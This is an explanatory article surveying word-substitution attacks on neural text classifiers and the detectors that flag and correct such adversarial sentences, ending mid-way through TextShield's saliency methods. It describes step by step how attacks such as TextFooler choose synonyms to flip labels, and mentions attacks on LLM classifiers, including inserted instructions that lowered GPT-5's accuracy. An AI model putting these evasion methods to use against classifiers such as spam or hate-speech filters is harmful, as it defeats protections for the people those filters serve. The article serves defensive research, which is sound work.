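# Detecting Adversarial Sentences in Text Classification and Correcting the Predictions

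## Word-substitution attacks and the kinds of defence against them

Text classification assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed set of categories. Spam filters do this, as do systems that sort news by topic, judge whether a review is favourable or look for hate speech on social media. Most of these systems now rely on neural networks trained on labelled examples. The networks usually label ordinary text correctly, but an attacker can often make them give a wrong label by replacing a few words with near-synonyms. A spammer, for instance, can reword a message until it passes the filter, without changing the offer it makes to a human reader. Researchers have proposed several kinds of defence. Some try to detect altered sentences, and a few of those also repair the sentences so that the classifier can label them correctly.

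### What counts as an adversarial sentence

The victim classifier is the one that the attacker targets and the defender wants to protect. It computes a probability for each category given an input sentence X, then labels X with the most probable category. In this field, "sentence" can refer to a longer text, such as a film review of two hundred words. A benign sentence is an input that no attacker has altered. An adversarial sentence is a benign sentence that someone has altered so that the victim classifier changes its label, although the meaning is supposed to stay the same.

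*TextShield* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which presents a defence that both detects and repairs such sentences, expresses this as two conditions. The victim classifier must give the altered sentence X* a different label from X, and each new word must lie within a distance δ of the word it replaces. The distance is measured between the words' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words so that those with similar uses lie close together.

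These conditions leave a gap, because they do not mention the correct label. "Good" and "bad" turn up in much the same contexts, so ordinary embeddings can place them near each other, and a swap between them could meet both conditions while simply reversing the review. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding*, close the gap with an oracle c, an imaginary classifier that is always right. Writing f for the victim classifier, they require

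f(X*) ≠ c(X*) = c(X) = f(X).

The victim classifier labels the benign sentence correctly but mislabels the altered sentence, even though both have the same correct label.

Nobody has such an oracle, so attacks use approximations. Many search for synonyms in "counter-fitted" embeddings, which were adjusted with lists of synonyms and antonyms to push antonyms apart. Some also score the similarity of the original and altered sentences and reject any change that lowers the score too far. How well these checks preserve meaning is a separate question, and *Evasion Attacks* (2026) includes meaning, fluency and the change of label among the things a robustness test has to examine.

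### How an attack chooses its words

Most word-substitution attacks assume black-box access, meaning the attacker cannot inspect the network but can submit texts and see the label and its probability. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, which is a good example to follow step by step.

It begins by ranking the words of the sentence by influence. It deletes each word w in turn and measures how far the probability of the correct label y falls:

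influence of w = P(y | X) − P(y | X without w).

If deleting a word changes the predicted label, TextFooler adds the rise in the new label's probability to the word's importance score. It skips words such as "the" and "when" because replacing them would make the sentence ungrammatical.

TextFooler then works down the ranking. For each word, it collects up to 50 close synonyms, keeps those with the same part of speech, and drops any that make the sentence too dissimilar from the original. It tries the rest on the victim classifier. If any flip the label, TextFooler takes the one that keeps the sentence most similar to the original, and stops. If none do, it keeps the candidate that gives the correct label the lowest probability and moves on to the next word. The swaps accumulate, so the fifth can flip the label even if no single swap would have. Against a classifier for film reviews averaging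 215 words, the procedure changed 6.1% of the words, or about 13 per review, and needed 1,134 queries.

Other attacks vary the source of the synonyms or the way of searching:

- PWWS (Probability Weighted Word Saliency), by Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, takes synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database of English. It orders the words by multiplying the drop that the best synonym causes by a weight that grows with the word's saliency, which here means the drop when an "unknown" token stands in the word's place.
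- GA, the genetic algorithm of Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, keeps a population of altered versions, recombines those nearest to flipping the label and makes further random swaps.
- IGA, an improved genetic algorithm, comes from Wang, Jin and He (2019), in *Natural Language Adversarial Attack and Defense in Word Level*, an earlier version of the synonym-encoding paper. It can change the same position up to five times, even back to the original word, which helps the search out of a bad early choice.
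- BERT-Attack, by Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, gets its candidates from BERT, a pretrained language model that can propose words to fit a context. BERT's proposals mix synonyms with antonyms, so for sentiment tasks the attack filters the antonyms out.

*Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of a PWWS attack on RoBERTa, a refined version of BERT. RoBERTa labels "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" positive with a probability of 99.9%. PWWS replaces "smart" with "impertinent" and "sweet" with "odoriferous". RoBERTa then labels the result, "a impertinent odoriferous and playful romantic comedy", negative with a probability of 56.3%. The new words are synonyms of the originals in some contexts, since a smart reply can be impertinent and a sweet flower is odoriferous. But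 neither sense suits a film, and the article "a" is now wrong.

Some attacks leave less obvious traces. In an example from Alzantot and colleagues, a scathing film review was altered by changing "terrible" to "horrific" or "horrifying", "considered" to "regarded" and "kids" to "youngsters". Their classifier's prediction went from 78.0% negative to 59.8% positive, although the review's meaning had hardly changed.

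### How much accuracy the attacks remove

Five public datasets recur in the experiments:

- IMDB has 25,000 strongly positive or negative film reviews for training and 25,000 for testing, as Stanford's *Large Movie Review Dataset* page describes.
- AG News, which Zhang, Zhao and LeCun (2015), in *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification*, assembled from the titles and descriptions of news articles, has four topics and 120,000 training texts.
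- Yahoo! Answers, from the same paper, has 1.4 million training texts, each a question with its best answer, under ten topics.
- Yelp, again from that paper, has 560,000 training reviews, with a positive or negative label derived from the reviewer's stars.
- SST-2 is the two-class version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of 11,855 sentences that Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013) presented in *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*. Its test set has 1,821 sentences.

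The usual measure is accuracy under attack, the share of attacked sentences that the classifier still labels correctly. Li and colleagues compared three attacks on BERT classifiers, and the table shows accuracy under each attack, with the share of words changed in brackets.

| Dataset | Before attack | GA | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 90.9% | 45.7% (4.9%) | 13.6% (6.1%) | 11.4% (4.4%) |
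| Yelp | 95.6% | 31.0% (10.1%) | 6.6% (12.8%) | 5.1% (4.1%) |
| AG News | 94.2% | 51% (16.9%) | 12.5% (22.0%) | 10.6% (15.4%) |

The GA figure for IMDB is rough because it comes from only 50 reviews. The other columns leave little doubt that replacing a few words can make a good classifier fail, at least on reviews. Li and colleagues suspect that the classifiers judge a long review by a handful of its words, which would explain why so few changes are enough. AG News texts are only about 43 words long, and the attacks had to replace between a sixth and a fifth of the text, or more. Older networks did worse than BERT. In tests by Jin and colleagues, TextFooler cut the IMDB accuracy of a convolutional network from 89.2% to 0.0%, and that of an LSTM, a network that processes words in sequence, from 89.8% to 0.3%.

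Such figures do not transfer well between papers. For TextFooler against an undefended BERT, Shen and colleagues report 28.0% on IMDB and 45.5% on AG News, whereas Jin and colleagues reported 13.6% and 12.5%. A defence has less accuracy to recover when it starts from 45.5%. For IGA against an undefended convolutional network, Shen and colleagues give 13.3% on IMDB and 19.6% on Yahoo. Wang, Jin and He had published exactly those numbers for GSA, a simpler greedy search, and had reported 0.9% and 8.9% for IGA. The most likely explanation is a mislabelled column. If so, the "IGA" baselines are actually results for GSA, a weaker attack.

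Accuracy under attack also depends on which sentences are counted. Mozes and colleagues attack only the sentences that the classifier got right and count its existing mistakes as errors, so their figure covers the whole test set. Other experimenters keep only the successful attacks, so the undefended classifier scores zero on them by definition. Some papers instead report the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that produce a wrong label. TextFooler lowered BERT's accuracy on IMDB from 90.9% to 13.6%, so it succeeded on about 85% of the reviews that BERT had classified correctly.

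### Current classifiers

Models newer than BERT (2018) are still easy to fool. Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, write that attacks often succeed more than 90% of the time against state-of-the-art transformers, the family of networks that includes BERT and RoBERTa. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*, collected results from classifiers for misinformation and machine-generated text. Word-level changes reduced a misinformation classifier's accuracy from 77.8% to 22.7%. Synonym replacement reduced the AUC of a RoBERTa model for detecting machine-generated text from 99.63% to 51.06%, on a measure where random guessing scores 50%.

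Many users now ask a large language model for the label instead of training a classifier. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) calls this a zero-shot LLM classifier and attacks it with altered sentences that keep their meaning but change the model's answer. Such a model typically answers in words, so the attacker may have no probabilities to guide the search. *Confidence Elicitation* (2025) instead asks the model how confident it is and uses the stated confidence to guide the word swaps. It compares this method with other attacks, including SSPAttack, which needs only the label. SSPAttack replaces many words at once until the label changes, then restores as many of the original words as it can. Another, Self-Fool Word Sub, has the model itself rewrite the sentence with synonyms, in up to twenty attempts. Withholding probabilities therefore makes the search harder but does not prevent it.

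*Semantics as a Shield* (2025) tests better-known models, but against a different attack, which adds an instruction to the text and leaves the existing words unchanged. GPT-5's accuracy at sentiment classification fell from 93.0% to 47.5%, Llama 3.2's from 89.0% to 67.5%, and GPT-4o's from 90.5% to 85.0%. GPT-5, the newest of the three, lost the most accuracy. These results do not show how well the models handle synonyms, because a model that follows an inserted instruction might still classify a text correctly when "horrific" replaces "terrible".

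### Three families of defence

A defender can change the classifier, for example by retraining it on adversarial sentences. Wang and colleagues change it by giving all the synonyms in a cluster the same code before the network processes them. A defender can also aim for certified robustness, a proof that no substitution from a stated set can change the label of a given input. *S-GBT* (2026) is a recent example. A third option is to leave the victim classifier unchanged and add a detector that decides whether an input is adversarial, as *RTD-Guard* (2026) does.

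A detection-only defence flags a sentence but does not give it a replacement label. A detect-and-correct pipeline such as TextShield passes the flagged sentence to a corrector, which changes some of the words, and the victim classifier then labels the new version.

Detectors need measures of their own. Suppose someone tests a detector on 1,000 adversarial and 1,000 benign sentences, with these invented results:

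| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 800 | 200 |
| Benign | 100 | 900 |

Recall is the share of adversarial sentences that the detector flags, here 800 of 1,000, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of benign sentences that it wrongly flags, here 10%. Precision, the share of flags that are right, is 800 of 900, or 88.9%. F1 combines precision and recall in a single number, their harmonic mean:

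F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 84.2%.

F1 depends on the proportion of adversarial sentences in the test set. If there were only 100 adversarial sentences and 1,000 benign ones, the same detector would flag 80 of the adversarial sentences and the same 100 benign ones. Its F1 would drop to 57.1%, although its recall and false positive rate would be unchanged. Mozes and colleagues used equal numbers of both kinds, so their F1 scores apply to that balance.

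Most detectors compute a score for each sentence and flag those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more adversarial sentences but also raises more false alarms, so a single pair of recall and false positive rate describes performance at only one threshold. AUC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate, summarizes performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, with ties counting half.

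For a pipeline that also repairs, the corresponding measure is restored accuracy, which is the victim classifier's accuracy on attacked sentences after the repair. The baseline is the same classifier's accuracy under the same attack without repair.

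## Detection from word frequency, confidence changes and context

A detector receives a text without its correct label or a benign version for comparison, so it has to look for traces left by word substitutions. Substitutes tend to be rarer than the words they replace and often fit the context poorly. The wrong label may also depend on so few substitutes that hiding a single word restores the original label. Detectors that use these traces differ in accuracy and in what they require from the victim classifier. Those requirements often determine whether a detector is usable.

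### Rare words

When an attacker replaces a word with a synonym, most of the available choices are less common than the original. For example, "smart" might become "impertinent". Mozes and colleagues measured this gap by counting how often each word occurs in the classifier's training data and taking the natural logarithm. When PWWS attacked RoBERTa on IMDB, the replaced words had a mean log frequency of 6.9 and the substitutes had a mean of 4.4, which correspond to roughly 1,000 and 80 occurrences. Some substitutes never occur in the training data, but excluding them only raises the second mean to 5.0. The gap is narrower on SST-2, where the means are 4.8 and 2.9, or 4.8 and 4.0 without the unseen words.

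Their detector, frequency-guided word substitutions (FGWS), tries to undo the swaps. It takes every word whose log frequency lies below a threshold δ and collects candidates for it from WordNet and from the word's nearest neighbours in an embedding space. It then puts in the most frequent candidate, provided that this is more common than the word already there. Call the resulting sentence X′, and let y be the label that the victim classifier gave to the incoming sentence X. FGWS flags X if

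P(y | X) − P(y | X′) > γ.

In the sentence about a romantic comedy, PWWS replaced "smart" and "sweet" with "impertinent" and "odoriferous", and RoBERTa labelled the result negative with a probability of 56.3%. When FGWS restores the original words, RoBERTa labels the sentence positive with a probability of 99.9%, so the probability of "negative" drops by about 56 percentage points. FGWS also substitutes words in benign sentences, usually with little effect. The substitutions changed RoBERTa's accuracy by only 0.2 points on benign IMDB reviews and 1.8 points on benign SST-2 sentences.

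Mozes and colleagues set γ so that FGWS would flag at most 10% of benign validation sentences. To set δ, they attacked the validation set with a simple method called Prioritized, which picks words at random and replaces each with the WordNet synonym that most reduces the classifier's confidence, and they kept the value that detected these attacks best. The highest F1 they report for FGWS, 91.4% on IMDB, is against Prioritized, the same attack they used to tune δ. Against attacks not used for tuning, F1 on IMDB was 85.4% for GA and 82.3% for PWWS. On SST-2 it was 67.7% for GA and 74.2% for PWWS.

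FGWS has no frequency difference to detect when a substitute is as common as the original word. Mozes and colleagues restricted the attacks to equally frequent substitutes, but this left far fewer words to choose from and made the attacks much weaker, so the experiment did not show how well FGWS would detect a strong attack of this kind. Later tests on BAE, an attack from 2020, give a partial answer. BAE was not designed to evade a frequency detector, but it uses BERT to find words that fit the context, which makes it less dependent on rare synonyms. *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!* (Mosca, Rando-Ramirez and colleagues, 2022) reports that FGWS had an F1 of 65.6% against BAE on IMDB and 55.8% on AG News. On a set of Rotten Tomatoes film reviews, which average about 19 words, FGWS caught only 18.5% of the adversarial sentences.

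### Confidence when one word is missing

Mosca and colleagues ignore frequency and watch how the classifier reacts when a word disappears. Most attacks stop as soon as the label flips, so the wrong label tends to be precarious, and hiding one of the swapped words may be enough to bring back the old one. Their detector replaces each word w in turn with an "unknown" token and reads the classifier's logits, the raw scores for each category from which it computes the probabilities. If y\* is the label of the full text and f(y) is the logit of category y, the word-level differential reaction (WDR) is

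WDR(w) = f(y\*) − the highest f(y) among the other categories, with w hidden.

A positive value means the label stays the same without the word, and a negative value means it changes. The difference between two logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, so the defender can compute it from a service that returns probabilities. WDR is similar to the saliency that PWWS uses to choose words, but the defender has to measure it for the predicted label, which may be wrong.

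In one example, a reviewer calls a film "absolutely the worst trash" and "a sick joke". The attack changes "worst" to "tough" and "sick" to "silly", which flips the classifier's label from negative to positive. With "tough" hidden, the negative logit is 2.14 and the positive logit is −1.50, so WDR is −3.64. Hiding "silly" gives a WDR of −2.75. Hiding "absolutely", which the attack didn't change, gives 0.79, so the label stays positive. In the original review, even hiding "worst", the most influential word, gives a WDR of 3.43.

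The detector sorts the scores for all the words in a text and passes the list to XGBoost, a learning method that combines many small decision trees. Mosca and colleagues trained it on 3,000 IMDB reviews, half of them benign and half adversarial sentences from PWWS. It reached an F1 of 92.1% on new reviews under the same attack. Without retraining, its F1 was 94.2% against TextFooler, 88.0% against BAE and 93.1% on AG News, a different task with four categories instead of two. The list of scores contains no information about the topic, which probably explains why a detector trained on film reviews also works on news. Mosca and colleagues repeated the tests with a detector trained on AG News. Over the 28 combinations of classifier, dataset and attack, WDR's F1 was on average 9 points higher than that of FGWS.

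Detection is harder on short texts. On the short Rotten Tomatoes reviews attacked with PWWS, WDR's F1 fell to 74.1%, below FGWS's 78.9%. Its recall was still 85.1%, so false alarms must account for much of the loss. The label of a benign one-line review can depend on a single adjective, and hiding that adjective flips the label just as hiding an attacker's substitute would.

False alarms also deserve more weight than Mosca and colleagues give them when they discuss the detection threshold. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.15 raised recall on IMDB from 95.2% to 98.4%. They describe the drawback as small because F1 fell by only about two points, but the false positive rate rose from 10.5% to 17.7%, a noticeable increase for a service that receives mostly benign text. The service would also pay noticeably more for computing, because WDR runs the victim classifier once for every word, or about 160 times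 for a typical IMDB review.

### Votes over altered copies

An attacker searches for a combination of words that happens to fool the classifier. Changing some words at random is likely to break that combination, but should not change the prediction for a benign sentence. In *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote*, Wang, Xiong and He (2021) tested this idea on 1,000 AG News texts that a convolutional network had classified correctly. They attacked the texts with TextFooler and then hid 40% of the words at random. Accuracy on the benign texts stayed above 90%, and the network recovered the correct label for about half of the adversarial ones. Replacing words with random synonyms worked better than hiding them, since it preserved more of the meaning.

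The RS&V detector makes 25 copies of the input text. In each copy, it replaces 60% of the words with random synonyms, or 80% for the long IMDB reviews, but leaves the most common words unchanged. It adds up the classifier's logits over all the copies and flags the text if the category with the highest total differs from the classifier's label for the original text. It also offers that category as a correction.

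TextFooler altered a news item about web browsers so that the network classified it as world news, with a probability of 54.2%. The copies RS&V makes can be clumsy, and one copy of this item contains the phrase "a security flaw that blue users at risk". The network's combined prediction for the copies was still science and technology, with a confidence of 93.6%.

Wang and colleagues compared RS&V with FGWS under five attacks. With BERT on IMDB, mean F1 was 96.5% for RS&V and 91.8% for FGWS. With the convolutional network on AG News, the scores were 93.2% and 84.4%. The narrowest margin was on Yahoo with RoBERTa, 89.8% against 87.7%. RS&V seems to use more copies than it needs, as accuracy hardly changed beyond about ten.

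*VoteTRANS* (Nguyen-Son, Hidano and colleagues, 2023) detects adversarial sentences by changing one word at a time, and needs only the classifier's predicted labels. It relies on the observation that very few rewordings of a sentence fool the classifier. In one example, PWWS altered a news item about "a project to test wireless public transport", which belongs under science and technology. Changing "test" to "tryout" did not fool the convolutional network, and neither did combining "tryout" with "radio" or "tuner" in place of "wireless". Only "tryout radiocommunication" did, which moved the item to business. A defender can detect an adversarial sentence by trying similar variants if those variants get the correct label.

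VoteTRANS uses the synonym list of a known attack, such as PWWS, and tries every permitted synonym for each word in the text. The labels of these variants count as votes. If the majority for any word disagrees with the text's original label, or the vote is tied, VoteTRANS flags the text. *CHECKHARD* (Nguyen-Son, Ung and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version by mostly the same team, flags a text when the share of changed labels for some word exceeds a threshold. That threshold has to come from validation data, and the majority vote removes the need for it.

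VoteTRANS had a mean F1 of 93.0% over 14 combinations of classifier, dataset and attack, compared with 85.4% for WDR and 77.5% for FGWS. The test setup helped VoteTRANS in two ways. It used a second classifier, usually RoBERTa, alongside the victim, and this classifier often still labels a text correctly after an attack aimed at the victim. It also took its synonyms from the same attack that had altered the texts. The second classifier may not matter much, since in a test on AG News VoteTRANS scored 95.2% without it and 96.5% with it, compared with 91.1% for WDR. Knowing the attack can make a large difference on short texts. Against BAE on the Rotten Tomatoes reviews, F1 fell from 79.1% to 65.5%, below WDR's 68.5%, when the synonyms came from PWWS instead.

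VoteTRANS also takes longer on benign text because it has to check every word. On adversarial text, it stops at the first word that reveals the attack, so it finishes most adversarial sentences quickly. With RoBERTa voting on IMDB, a benign review took 47 times as long as an adversarial review. Most deployed classifiers receive far more benign text than attacks, so they would usually need the longer check.

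### Internal features and perplexity

A defender who runs the classifier can look inside it. Before BERT chooses a label, it condenses the text into a list of 768 numbers, the text's features, and its last layer reads the label from them. Training texts with the same label have similar features and form a cluster. An attack pushes a sentence across the boundary between two clusters, but it need not push it anywhere near the middle of the second. Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, built robust density estimation (RDE) on this. RDE describes the cluster for label k by a Gaussian distribution with mean μₖ and covariance Σₖ. For an incoming text with features z and predicted label k, it computes a likelihood proportional to

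exp(−½ (z − μₖ)ᵀ Σₖ⁻¹ (z − μₖ))

and flags the text if the likelihood is low, meaning that the text looks unlike the training texts with that label.

Fitting such a distribution in 768 dimensions is difficult because many dimensions are redundant, which makes the inverse of Σₖ unstable, and a few outliers in the training texts can pull the mean away from the cluster. RDE reduces the features to 100 dimensions with kernel PCA, a method that keeps the directions in which the data vary most, including curved ones. It then fits the Gaussian to the most compact subset of the training texts and ignores the outliers. For BERT on Yelp under TextFooler, these steps raised AUC from 66.5% with a plain Gaussian to 96.4%. On IMDB, they raised it from 94.5% to 97.7%.

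RDE needs only a sample of the training texts, with no adversarial sentences, and fitting it took about 25 seconds. Yoo and colleagues tested it with BERT and RoBERTa on four datasets, using TextFooler, PWWS, BAE and TF-adj, a stricter TextFooler that accepts only very close substitutes. RDE had the highest AUC in 29 of the 30 combinations of model, dataset and attack. In five combinations, all with PWWS, FGWS caught more adversarial sentences than RDE at a false positive rate of 10%, which suggests that rare words remain a useful clue when an attack relies on them. SST-2, with a median length of 16 words, was again difficult. At the same false positive rate, RDE caught 48.0% of the adversarial sentences that BAE aimed at BERT on this dataset.

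The benchmark makes detection look easier than it would be in use. It contains roughly equal numbers of benign and adversarial sentences, and it leaves out attacks that failed. TF-adj fooled BERT on only about 11% of IMDB reviews. When Yoo and colleagues kept the resulting ratio of one adversarial sentence to nine benign ones, RDE's F1 dropped from 95.0% to 73.7%, while its AUC hardly changed. They also tried counting failed attempts as attacks to detect, and RDE's AUC fell sharply for BAE and TF-adj. A spam filter doesn't need to detect failed attacks, because they do it no harm, but a company that surveys customer opinion would want to discard manipulated reviews even if the attack failed.

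Yoo and colleagues also tested a signal that needs no access to the classifier at all. A language model such as GPT-2 estimates the probability of each word given the words before it. The perplexity of a text w₁, …, wₙ is

PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)),

which is high when the model finds the wording surprising. Against TextFooler, GPT-2's perplexity gave an AUC of 91.0% on AG News but 76.9% on IMDB. Against BAE the figures were 73.0% and 67.3%, and at a false positive rate of 10% it caught only 27.0% of the BAE reviews on IMDB. Yoo and colleagues concluded that it was inadequate as a detector. The likely trouble is that people write odd sentences without any help from an attacker. Film reviews are full of slang and slips, and edited news is more uniform, which would fit the better scores on AG News.

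### Words that look replaced

Perplexity judges a text as a whole and ignores the classifier. RTD-Guard, which appeared in March 2026, uses context to find suspicious words and then checks whether the classifier's answer depends on them. The words come from ELECTRA, a pretrained language model with an unusual training task. During its training, a generator network hid about 15% of the tokens (words or parts of words) in each text and filled the gaps with plausible alternatives. A second network, the discriminator, learned to tell for every token whether it was original or a replacement. An attacker also replaces words with plausible alternatives, so *RTD-Guard* takes the discriminator as it is, with no further training. The detector works in four steps:

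1. The discriminator gives each token a probability of being a replacement.
2. RTD-Guard masks the five tokens with the highest probabilities.
3. It queries the victim classifier twice, with the original text X and the masked text Xᵐ.
4. It computes S = (P(c | X) − P(c | Xᵐ))², where c is the label of the original text, and flags the text if S exceeds 0.09.

The threshold corresponds to a shift of 0.3 in probability. Because the shift is squared, a rise in confidence would count as much as a fall.

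In one AG News item, an attack changed "fraud squad chief" to "hoax battalion leiter". The classifier had labelled the original item science and technology, but it labelled the altered one world news with a probability of 0.54. After masking, it returned to science and technology with a probability of 0.96. That leaves at most 0.04 for world news, so S is at least 0.25, well above the threshold.

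The discriminator does not have to find every swap. In a report on Olympic cycling, the attack had changed 11 words, and the five masks covered only five of them. The altered phrases "routing bicycles" and "won the gold decorating" remained, yet the classifier returned to sport with a probability of 0.98. Finding the right words matters, but what RTD-Guard then does to them makes little difference. On AG News under TextFooler, masking the words gave an AUC of 98.4%, compared with 97.6% for deleting them and 98.0% for having a language model fill the gaps.

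Benign sentences also contain words that look like replacements. According to *RTD-Guard*, these are typically proper nouns, rare names and connecting words, which rarely determine the label. Masking them therefore lowers the classifier's confidence only slightly, which is one of the paper's reasons for preferring ELECTRA to gradients.

The paper compares RTD-Guard with six other detectors on Yoo and colleagues' benchmark, using BERT on AG News, IMDB and Yelp under four attacks. RTD-Guard scores highest or ties for first on AUC, F1 and recall at a 10% false positive rate in 11 of the 12 settings. The table gives each detector's AUC on AG News and the time it took for 2,444 texts on one graphics card.

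| Detector | TextFooler | PWWS | BAE | TF-adj | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 88.6% | 86.9% | 66.3% | 65.9% | 123.1 s |
| FGWS | 84.2% | 91.0% | 71.6% | 72.9% | 78.3 s |
| RDE | 97.1% | 95.6% | 95.3% | 95.4% | 63.9 s |
| WDR | 97.2% | 96.9% | 95.8% | 96.3% | 384.1 s |
| RTD-Guard | 98.4% | 98.3% | 97.8% | 97.5% | 35.3 s |

The exception is TF-adj on IMDB, where RTD-Guard's AUC of 96.5% is below RDE's 98.0% and WDR's 96.8%.

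RTD-Guard has a small lead over WDR and RDE, usually one to three points of AUC, and part of its lead over RDE may come from how the paper ran RDE. Yoo and colleagues' own AUC figures for RDE are higher in ten of the 12 settings, by up to 2.1 points. With those figures, RTD-Guard would still lead in most settings but would only tie on AG News under TF-adj. *RTD-Guard* leaves the voting method VoteTRANS out of the score comparison because of its computational demands and does not mention the other voting method, RS&V, so its results show only that RTD-Guard is the best of the detectors it tested.

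RTD-Guard has a clearer advantage in speed, taking about 14 milliseconds per text compared with 157 for WDR. A smaller ELECTRA discriminator, with 14 million parameters instead of 335 million, reduced the total time to 28.8 seconds. It still reached an AUC of 97.7% against TextFooler but lost 2.6 points against BAE.

The gap to FGWS is much wider. Against TextFooler, FGWS catches 82.4% of adversarial sentences at a false positive rate of 10%, but its AUC is only 84.2%, which is unusually low given that detection rate. This is probably because FGWS replaces only rare words. If a sentence contains no word rare enough to replace, X′ is identical to X and the score is exactly zero, whether or not the sentence was attacked. Lowering the threshold cannot separate such sentences, so accepting more false positives improves detection very little.

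### What each detector needs

The next table sets out what a defender needs in order to run each detector on a text of n words.

| Detector | Access to the victim classifier | Data for setting it up | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGWS | Probabilities | Word counts from the training data; some adversarial sentences to tune δ | 2 |
| WDR | Probabilities or logits | 2,400 to 3,000 texts, half of them adversarial | n + 1 |
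| RS&V | Probabilities or logits | Word counts from the training data; tuned settings | 26 |
| VoteTRANS | Labels | None; a second classifier is optional | Up to one for each synonym of each word |
| RDE | Internal features | A sample of the training texts | 1 |
| Perplexity | None | Texts for setting a threshold | 0 |
| RTD-Guard | Probabilities | Texts for setting a threshold | 2 |

The FGWS rule itself needs no adversarial data, and *RTD-Guard* classes FGWS with the detectors that need none. However, Mozes and colleagues used attacked sentences to choose δ, so a defender who followed their procedure would need some too.

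A company that hosts its own BERT classifier can use any of these methods, and RDE would cost it little. A customer who reaches the classifier through a paid service cannot see its features and may pay for every query, which rules out RDE and makes WDR expensive. RTD-Guard suits that customer best, at least for English. It needs a discriminator trained on the language of the text, and *RTD-Guard* warns that the current version is unreliable on multilingual input. If the service returns only a label, as a language model answering in words may do, VoteTRANS is the strongest method that still works as designed, but the customer has to pay for all the queries it makes.

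## How TextShield detects attacks from saliency

TextShield's detector suits only a defender who runs the victim classifier, because it needs the classifier's gradients as well as its predictions. It uses them to estimate, in four ways, how strongly the classifier's output depends on each word. Researchers first developed all four methods to explain the decisions of neural networks, mostly image classifiers. A small trained network then uses the four sets of estimates to classify the sentence as adversarial or not. Shen and colleagues justify the design with a short derivation, which proves less than they conclude from it. Their tests on BERT are more persuasive, although the detector's lead over WDR is probably smaller than they report.

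### Saliency as a gradient

A neural classifier receives each word as an embedding of several hundred numbers. If one of these numbers rose slightly, the probability of a label would rise or fall slightly too. The gradient lists these rates of change, one for each number in the embedding. For a word with embedding w in a sentence X, the saliency for label y is

r(w, y) = ∂P(y | X) / ∂w.

If the rate is 0.5, raising the number by 0.01 would raise the probability by about 0.005. The gradient describes only very small changes, but a single backward pass through the network, from output to input, computes it for every word at once. PWWS and WDR instead hide whole words, which is a large change and takes one query per word.

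Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used this gradient to show which pixels mattered to an image classifier. They started from a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results, so the size of the weight shows the pixel's importance. A linear function approximates a deep network close to any given image, and the gradient supplies that function's weights. They also interpreted the pixels with the largest gradient values as those that need the least change to affect the score the most.

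Simonyan and colleagues defined a pixel's saliency as the largest absolute derivative across its three colour channels. Shen and colleagues instead average a word's derivatives over the dimensions of its embedding. If they average the signed values, as their formula suggests, positive and negative derivatives cancel. A word with derivatives of 0.6 and −0.6 would then have a saliency of 0, rather than the 0.6 given by the earlier rule, even though a small change to its embedding could clearly alter the probability.

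The measure that TextShield works with is adaptive word importance (AWI), the absolute value of a word's saliency:

AWI(w, y) = |Δ(w, y)|,

where Δ stands for any of the four methods of computing saliency. A word that supports a label and a word that counts equally against it therefore have the same AWI.

### The four methods

Gradients have a well-known weakness. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, illustrate it with a network small enough to work through by hand. To adapt their example to text, let a and b be the strengths of two words that both make a film review negative, such as "worst" and "sick". The network computes

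h = max(0, 1 − a − b)

score = 1 − h.

The function max(0, ·), known as a ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The score for "negative" rises with a + b until it reaches 1 and then stays there, which is called saturation. When a and b are both 1, the review is plainly negative, but a small change to either word doesn't change the score, so both gradients are zero. Removing one of the words doesn't change the score either, so methods that hide one word at a time also miss both words.

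The vanilla gradient is simply the saliency defined above, and it gives both words 0 in the saturated case.

Guided backpropagation came from a different problem. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, wanted pictures of what neurons in the higher layers of an image network respond to, and an earlier technique produced no sharp pictures for those layers. Their method runs a backward pass but blocks the signal at some ReLUs. If z is the number that entered a ReLU on the way forward and g is the signal that reaches it on the way back, the ReLU passes on

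g if z > 0 and g > 0, and otherwise 0.

The pictures became sharper, although the result is no longer a true gradient, as Springenberg and colleagues note. Shen and colleagues describe guided backpropagation as keeping positive gradients and discarding negative ones, but they do not mention that the blocking happens at every ReLU. In the small example with a = 0.5 and b = 0.2, both words have a gradient of 1, so a filter applied only at the end would keep both. But the score falls as h rises, so the signal that reaches the ReLU is −1. Guided backpropagation blocks this signal and gives both words 0.

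The rule is also designed for networks with ReLUs. BERT uses a smoother function, GELU, instead, and an LSTM uses sigmoid and tanh. Shen and colleagues do not explain how they adapted the rule to these classifiers.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides up the score itself. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, objected that the gradient at a point has no direct relationship to the score at that point. Their method treats the score as the relevance of the output neuron and passes it backwards, layer by layer. A neuron j with relevance Rⱼ gives each neuron i that feeds it

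Rᵢ←ⱼ = (xᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ,

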